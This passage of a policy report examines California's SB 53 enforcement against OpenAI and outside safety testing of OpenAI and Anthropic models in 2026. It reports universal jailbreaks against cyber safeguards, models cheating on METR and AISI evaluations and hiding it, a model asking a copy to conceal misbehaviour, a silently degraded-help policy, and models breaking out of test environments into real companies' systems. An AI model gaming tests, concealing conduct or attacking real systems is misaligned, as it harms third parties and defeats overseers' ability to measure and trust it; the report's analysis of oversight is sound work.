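None of this settles whether the model had long-range autonomy. But OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, while treating it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure autonomy. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the safeguards under either reading of the table.

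The safeguards against misuse by outsiders, which were not part of the dispute, also had weaknesses. OpenAI's red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor that screens cyber requests, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute built one in about 10 hours that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI still concluded that the risk was "sufficiently minimized", reasoning that jailbreaks are hard to find and that other layers of monitoring would catch the people who used them. SB 53 gives the attorney general little basis for challenging that conclusion, because OpenAI chose the standard and doesn't define it in a measurable way.

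### What the state did

In February the attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument about autonomy came up again in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy". If so, OpenAI's February defence would not excuse missing safeguards for that model. The incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, released five months earlier, had the same ability.

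Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* dates the state's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to September 2026. At the end of that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The attorney general can therefore demand information in an investigation, even though SB 53 provides for no inspections.

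Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a much older and broader legal claim than anything in SB 53. The state has presented the case as being about cybersecurity incidents, and there appears to be no official ruling on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation.

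A fine under SB 53 would by itself have little effect on a company of OpenAI's size. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's own account of the dispute, compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. An official finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might harm it more than the fine.

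### One document for California and Europe

Developers that sell in Europe can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Like California's SB 53, the code expects them to write a safety framework and follow it. On outside assessment, SB 53 requires only disclosure, while the code's signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

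OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to address both regimes. The document serves as the framework that SB 53 requires in California and as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework for Europe. OpenAI's approach to outside assessment remains closer to California's. The company will document why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on recommendations from outside experts "as available and appropriate".

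The document covers four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It sets three capability tiers for each risk except manipulation, where OpenAI's approach is still exploratory. In cybersecurity and biology, the upper two tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework.

The new document is much less specific about safeguards. The Preparedness Framework attaches particular protections to each threshold, whereas the new document's section on safety mitigations commits OpenAI to "appropriate" ones and ties none of them to a tier. It has no equivalent of the line that caused the February dispute. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so a court might consider both, but OpenAI names only the new one as its framework under SB 53. If the state can enforce only that text, a complaint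 like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would be much harder to bring. Gallagher makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, which wrote a separate, less detailed compliance document shortly before SB 53 took effect.

Even so, the new document soon led to another complaint. In September, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of at least three more violations. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself, then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The complaint relies on both OpenAI's framework, in which the company writes that it reviews the tiers for each category of risk before accepting the remaining risk, and SB 53, which requires a summary of such assessments by the time of release.

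OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. This is a fair answer for cybersecurity and biology, because OpenAI published ratings under the Preparedness Framework and a reader can work out the matching tier. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, because the framework covers AI self-improvement, which is part of that risk, but has no rating for loss of control as a whole. OpenAI's best defence may be that it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

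### The law's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, examines how California should put the law into practice. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues value the law mainly as a source of evidence for later policy, and report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They also note that some dangers that had been hypothetical were documented in the year after the act passed, when models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

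The study calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks as a choice California still has to make. More detail would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex if it specified when each safeguard applies.

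Gallagher is more pessimistic about checking compliance, and argues that the law has no mechanism for independent verification. The text of the act largely supports this. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write themselves, and the attorney general acts after the fact. Some of the study's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome: one now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

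The act's definitions explain the study's concern about incident reports. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If a model broke out of a laboratory and into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer might have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

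## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: what outside testers could not confirm

SB 53 requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but outside tests can be inconclusive. This happened in 2026 with two models that OpenAI released. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not confirm that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, and METR could not reliably measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was.

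### Six hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and safeguards before its release. For the ability tests, OpenAI supplied one version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI thought the model might therefore be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it had a way in. The model failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Its scores were still rising when the runs reached AISI's limit on how much text the model could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

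AISI's experts also attacked the safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak within six hours. It drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a "configuration issue", and AISI could not verify that the final configuration was effective. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and the release went ahead.

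This account of the sequence comes from OpenAI, which did not explain in the card what the configuration issue was, who caused it, or why AISI did not test a corrected version before the release.

The safeguards may well have worked by then. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside red teams had found and verified. This is useful evidence, but mainly about known attacks. A retest by AISI would have shown whether a skilled team starting afresh could find a new jailbreak in another six hours.

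The safeguards also took less time to break than those of GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI needed six hours, compared with about ten for the earlier model, where its jailbreak worked on a smaller share of the requests. The comparison is rough because the requests may have differed and AISI's team had gained practice against OpenAI's defences.

### Why the version matters

GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards have several parts. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks answers in forbidden categories. OpenAI may review or suspend accounts that raise enough suspicion, and it gives verified security professionals looser limits. If any of these parts is set up wrongly during testing, the system could look weaker or stronger than the one the public will use. A test result therefore applies only to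 the configuration that the testers attacked.

The blocking layer was especially important for GPT-5.5 because the model's own refusals had become less reliable on one measure. On difficult cyber cases drawn from real use, 92.8% of its responses complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4.

A model can also change between testing and release. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint (saved version of the model). AISI reports that the newer checkpoint did better on cyber tests and was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Anyone relying on the earlier test would have underestimated the model's cyber abilities.

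A threshold check requires a version of the model without the filters, which the public will never get. AISI can have developers' cyber filters switched off for its capability tests. A safeguard check must instead use the filters exactly as users will encounter them. "An outside body tested the model" could refer to either kind of test, and neither can replace the other.

A developer could make this easy to follow by giving each configuration an identifier and listing in the system card which one each tester received and which one it released. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the gap in the GPT-5.5 test, which outsiders might not otherwise have learned about. With identifiers, they could find such gaps without relying on the developer to mention them.

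### GPT-5.6: retests that kept finding jailbreaks

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 family, with Sol as its most capable model, on 26 June 2026. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for this preview and decided separately on general release, which followed on 9 July.

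This time AISI was able to retest. Over several rounds, it reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked again. Its testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some allowed the model to complete long tasks, such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

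The retests were more conclusive than the GPT-5.5 test. OpenAI's fixes dealt with particular jailbreaks but did not make new ones hard for AISI to find.

OpenAI's other results are compatible with this, because they also involved fixing attacks that somebody had already found. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards running, and on none after further fixes. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch.

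OpenAI doesn't claim to have eliminated universal jailbreaks. It thinks some probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. By that standard, the hours AISI needed are hard to interpret. Real attackers can't see the classifiers' labels, so they would probably need longer than AISI did, but they can keep trying for months after the release. OpenAI also argues that serious cyberattacks take many successful steps, which its other safeguards would interrupt. AISI's findings led to fixes, but OpenAI itself again concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk and made the decision to release.

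### A measurement that moved from 11 hours to 270

METR was trying to find out how much Sol could do. METR (2026) published its results on the day of the preview. OpenAI had given it:

- the final checkpoint of the model
- a "railfree" version, without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for outside testing
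- updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project

The questionnaire came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

METR's main measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day. A time horizon of ten hours would mean that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, not that it can work for ten hours.

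Sol often cheated on these tasks. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

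| How METR treated detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows why the three estimates fall in this order. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3/10, or 30%. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the rate is 3/6, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, it is 7/10, or 70%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks in the first case, equal to their length in the second and longer in the third.

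Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This is why the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it might have been able to but cheated anyway. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, because METR could only count cheating as failure if it detected it. Any cheating it missed would have counted as honest success and raised the estimate.

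METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

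This conclusion is plausible because the Critical threshold is very high, but the argument is weaker than a successful measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under review, and the trend is only informative if Sol's improvement fits it, which an independent test is partly meant to check. OpenAI also made the stronger claim that Sol was below the High threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than Critical. METR's post neither confirms nor disputes that claim.

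### Cheating as a measurement problem

OpenAI thinks the model may cheat because it follows instructions better and its training made it more persistent, so it sometimes keeps going past the limits of the test. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

AISI's results support the idea that a model's measured cheating rate depends on the tests. Sol had the highest rate METR had detected, but in AISI's cyber evaluations it attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Cheating rates are therefore a poor way to compare models unless the models were given the same tests.

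Cheating is not unique to Sol. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes to mean that the details of a model's training have a large influence.

AISI found that two easy ways to look for cheating were unreliable. The first is to ask the model whether it did anything prohibited, but models did not consistently report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The second is to read the chain of thought, but it often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, the model discussed there whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI used another AI model to search for cheating at scale, but that monitor can also miss cases, so its counts are lower bounds.

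AISI has people review the transcripts for its published capability results. This is slow, and AISI warns that faster releases could leave outside testers with too little time. A team that finds widespread cheating the day before a launch can report that the score is unreliable, but it doesn't have time to redesign the tasks and run them again.

Cheating is also evidence about the model's character. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

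Transformer is less reassured, citing Apollo Research's finding that Sol said it was being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5. Sol might have been less aware of being tested, or it might have stopped saying so, and OpenAI's card acknowledges that the data fit both explanations. METR's argument works for overt misbehaviour, but the incidents OpenAI caught can't show how many it missed. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because answering that question requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

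### The note at the top of METR's post

METR opened its post with a warning about its independence. It had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and because it had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

According to a footnote, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was free to publish the parts that depended only on information that had become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it called the exercise "an excellent step forward".

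There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed anything, but readers would probably see no sign even if a company had suppressed an unfavourable finding, because the tester would not be allowed to tell them. METR's disclosure helps because it lets readers give the result less weight for this reason.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the company's reasons for these arrangements. Non-disclosure agreements let OpenAI share confidential information that testers need. It reviews their publications to protect that information and check factual accuracy. It gives deeper access, such as to models that answer any request, only when an evaluation needs it, because such access requires strict security. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors so that the field can sustain itself, although some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

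Most of this is reasonable, because a tester who published details of an unreleased model or a working jailbreak could do real harm. Reviewing for accuracy is more delicate, because a company that disagrees with a finding may sincerely consider it inaccurate. METR's understanding of how its own work would be reviewed was informal and did not include accuracy.

OpenAI's post also includes sample contract terms, which are stricter than its description of them. Testers may publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released to the public, and whatever the tester discovered by using it. This restriction no longer covers a version once it is public, but a version without safeguards is normally never released, so results obtained with it could stay confidential after the launch. Another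 excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. These terms are only illustrations, and METR's may differ.

The position has improved since METR's earliest work. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, under agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. More recently, METR has published unfavourable conclusions after seeing confidential material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said it did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research.

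Money is a smaller concern with METR, which is funded by donations. But the companies it assesses give it model access and free usage, so a company that disliked its findings could make its work harder.

### What a usable outside check needs

The two releases suggest five requirements:

- **Access.** For a threshold check, testers need the model without safeguards and with its reasoning visible. For a safeguard check, they need the complete protected system, preferably with a view of what the monitors flag.
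- **Time.** Testers need long enough to read transcripts, investigate odd results and repeat tests that went wrong.
- **The final configuration.** The developer must be able to show that testers had the version it is releasing.
- **A retest after fixes.** Testers must be free to look for new attacks as well as repeating old ones.
- **Freedom to publish.** The developer may remove secrets, but it should have no veto over the conclusions.

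It is hard to meet all five at once. The final configuration exists only once the developer stops making fixes, usually just before launch, when there is least time to test it. A developer could solve this by freezing the safeguards for a fixed period before release, perhaps two weeks. If testers found a serious problem, the developer would fix it and restart the period. AISI found new jailbreaks in every round with GPT-5.6, so this rule could have delayed that release indefinitely. The developer would therefore also need to say in advance what result is good enough, such as no universal jailbreak within 40 hours of expert work.

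The more a company shows its testers, the less freely they can publish, because more of their reasoning depends on information the company can keep secret. Testers can reduce the company's worries by handling that information carefully. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But good security does not remove the company's veto over publication. A contract could end that veto by allowing the company to redact only specified kinds of secrets, and by letting the tester publish its overall conclusion and state that something had been redacted.

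When a test is too expensive for outsiders to run, they can review the developer's methods instead. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in 2025. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further, and few outside organisations had the equipment to find out. Assessors reviewed OpenAI's experiments and recommended changes. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can judge those decisions, but they have to trust that OpenAI ran the experiments as described.

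METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for judging the risks of misaligned AI than checks on a single model at its public release (*Progress Report March*, 2026). Periodic assessments avoid the rush before a launch and cover models that staff already use internally. METR's *Updates* list one such project from October 2026, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. However, a periodic assessment can't confirm that a particular release met its conditions, because the safeguards may change again before the next model comes out.

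## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: from restricted access to general release

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

The restricted programme, Project Glasswing, included 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker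 crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

### What had to be true before general release

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but it wanted the public to have models of that class eventually. It wrote in April that it first needed to "make progress" on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try these safeguards first on a model from its weaker Opus line. It did not specify how it would measure progress or what result would be good enough, and it gave no outside body a role in deciding when the safeguards were ready.

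When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it described the April condition more strictly. It wrote that the safeguards had to be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" and that they had become "robust enough for a general release". But the same post said that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that Anthropic aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Reliable prevention is a more demanding standard than progress, which almost any improvement would satisfy. Making jailbreaks slow and costly is somewhere in between, but nobody can test whether Anthropic has met that standard without knowing how slow and how costly they must be.

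None of this came from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic states in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than the policy required, but because the release condition was outside the policy, it had little legal force. SB 53 makes a developer follow its published framework, and a promise in a launch announcement is probably not part of that framework.

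The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes its risk analysis, and Anthropic included one in the system card on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was too late. The disagreement is over when deployment began. Anthropic treated its April announcement as the release, but wrote in it that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If their access counted as deployment, Anthropic missed the deadline.

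### How large was the leap?

Anthropic justified the restriction by describing Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Two days after Fable's launch, Epoch AI checked both claims against the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Later evidence supported the claim about exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had argued that the two models were equally good relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models were already close to the maximum score.

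The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the rise may have come from partners searching more. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

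Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage at this task was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. If attackers already had AI help finding flaws, they still had to exploit them mostly by themselves, so this conclusion does not undermine the case for restricting the model.

The model's effect on real targets was also uncertain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But as Quinn reported, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic was therefore acting on weak evidence about how much damage the model would do, despite strong evidence that it had a dangerous skill.

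### The June evidence, part by part

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered without the cyber safeguards and only to Glasswing members. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

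Anthropic kept its promise to try the safeguards on an Opus model first. ITPro reported that Anthropic was testing new cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 to prepare for a later release of Mythos. The launch post does not include Anthropic's findings from the trial.

The evidence that the safeguards "detect and block" came from several kinds of test, whose results Anthropic published at launch.

| Test | Result | Main limit |
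|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks with the classifiers on | Fable made no progress | Nobody tried to evade the classifiers |
| An outside partner's single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable complied with none | Real attackers adapt over many turns |
| An automated attacker with 400 turns, able to start again when blocked | Fable resisted better than earlier public Claude models | The tasks were short and mostly simple |
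| A bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Depends on the skill of those who took part |
| AISI's attack on the safeguards | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | AISI had only a brief initial period |

The benchmark result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking. For those tests, Anthropic set Fable to refuse outright, but real users whose requests are flagged get an answer from Opus 4.8. That model also has considerable hacking skill. On one benchmark of complete attacks, it succeeded in 16.6% of runs, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5. The classifiers are meant to keep users from Mythos 5's extra ability, and Opus 4.8's own safeguards have to prevent misuse of the ability it already has.

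The bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, but by the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with one for every 333 hours of similar work, or about one working week for eight people. The result still compares well with that for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI's red teams found six universal jailbreaks in a somewhat longer search. How much better it is depends on whether the two groups were equally skilled and had similar access, which can't be determined from the published figures.

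AISI's result is the most important because the institute had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards within six hours. It did not break Fable's in its initial testing period, but it was still making progress when that period ended, and Anthropic released the model without waiting to see whether more time would be enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is a fair summary of the tests, but it does not show that the safeguards "reliably prevent misuse". Anthropic met the April condition as written, mainly because its wording required so little.

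Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same judgment might have been harder to defend under the threshold's older wording, which Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier. The judgment had limited effect on public access, because Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 anyway.

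Anthropic did not wait for AISI before releasing Fable. It wrote that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. Because it was uncertain, it blocked more harmless requests, which let it launch sooner than if it had done further testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release. Goldman (2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, though there is no evidence that the filing set the date.

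### A reversal and a withdrawal

Within three days of the launch, Anthropic changed one of Fable's safeguards and then withdrew the model. Only the withdrawal is closely related to the April condition.

Anthropic changed a safeguard against using Fable to develop rival frontier models. The safeguard was there because Anthropic worried about speeding up developers whose protections might be weaker than its own. At first, Fable was to give less effective help with such work without telling the user, and Anthropic had disclosed this only in the system card. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Fable now visibly passes these requests to an Opus model.

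This reversal did not change the hacking safeguards. The original policy could have misled outside testers, because a researcher measuring how well Fable does AI development would have received deliberately weakened answers and might have unknowingly reported that the model was less capable than it is.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. It suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and said that a narrow jailbreak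 was no reason to recall a model.

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

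Anthropic argues that Amazon's finding did not show that the safeguards had failed, because the classifiers deliberately cover a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and the jailbreak reached only into this margin. If weaker public models could do the same work, the jailbreak did not produce one of the "most dangerous outputs" that Anthropic had promised to block. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Its defence is reasonable, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the comparison with weaker models, and the government did not explain in its letter what standard it was applying.

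The underlying trouble was that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to count as a failure. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
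- how easily others could obtain it

Such a scale could make a release condition much more testable. A developer might promise to withdraw a model if anyone found a jailbreak above a stated score. One weakness is that the score for "existing tools" depends on what other companies have released. As public models become better at hacking, the same jailbreak would score lower, even if it did just as much damage.

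### Models that entered real systems

The April condition was about people misusing a model. In July, Anthropic learned that its models had attacked real organisations during the company's safety testing.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the incidents it found. Each model involved was doing a hacking exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open.

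Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because they shared a name, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. An internal research model broke into another company's systems, then stopped when it identified them as real. Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

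Anthropic changed its explanation between the two disclosures. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models thought they were in a simulation. By September it had tested the models' belief by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied on their stated beliefs.

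Anthropic was also less reassured than before by the research model, its newest at the time, which had stopped its attack on its own. When Anthropic reran that transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

These findings don't directly contradict the June claim about Fable, because the classifiers were off during the tests and Anthropic found that they would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. But Glasswing members use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers, so the model's own judgment matters more in their case. The problem can also occur when internet access isn't opened by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

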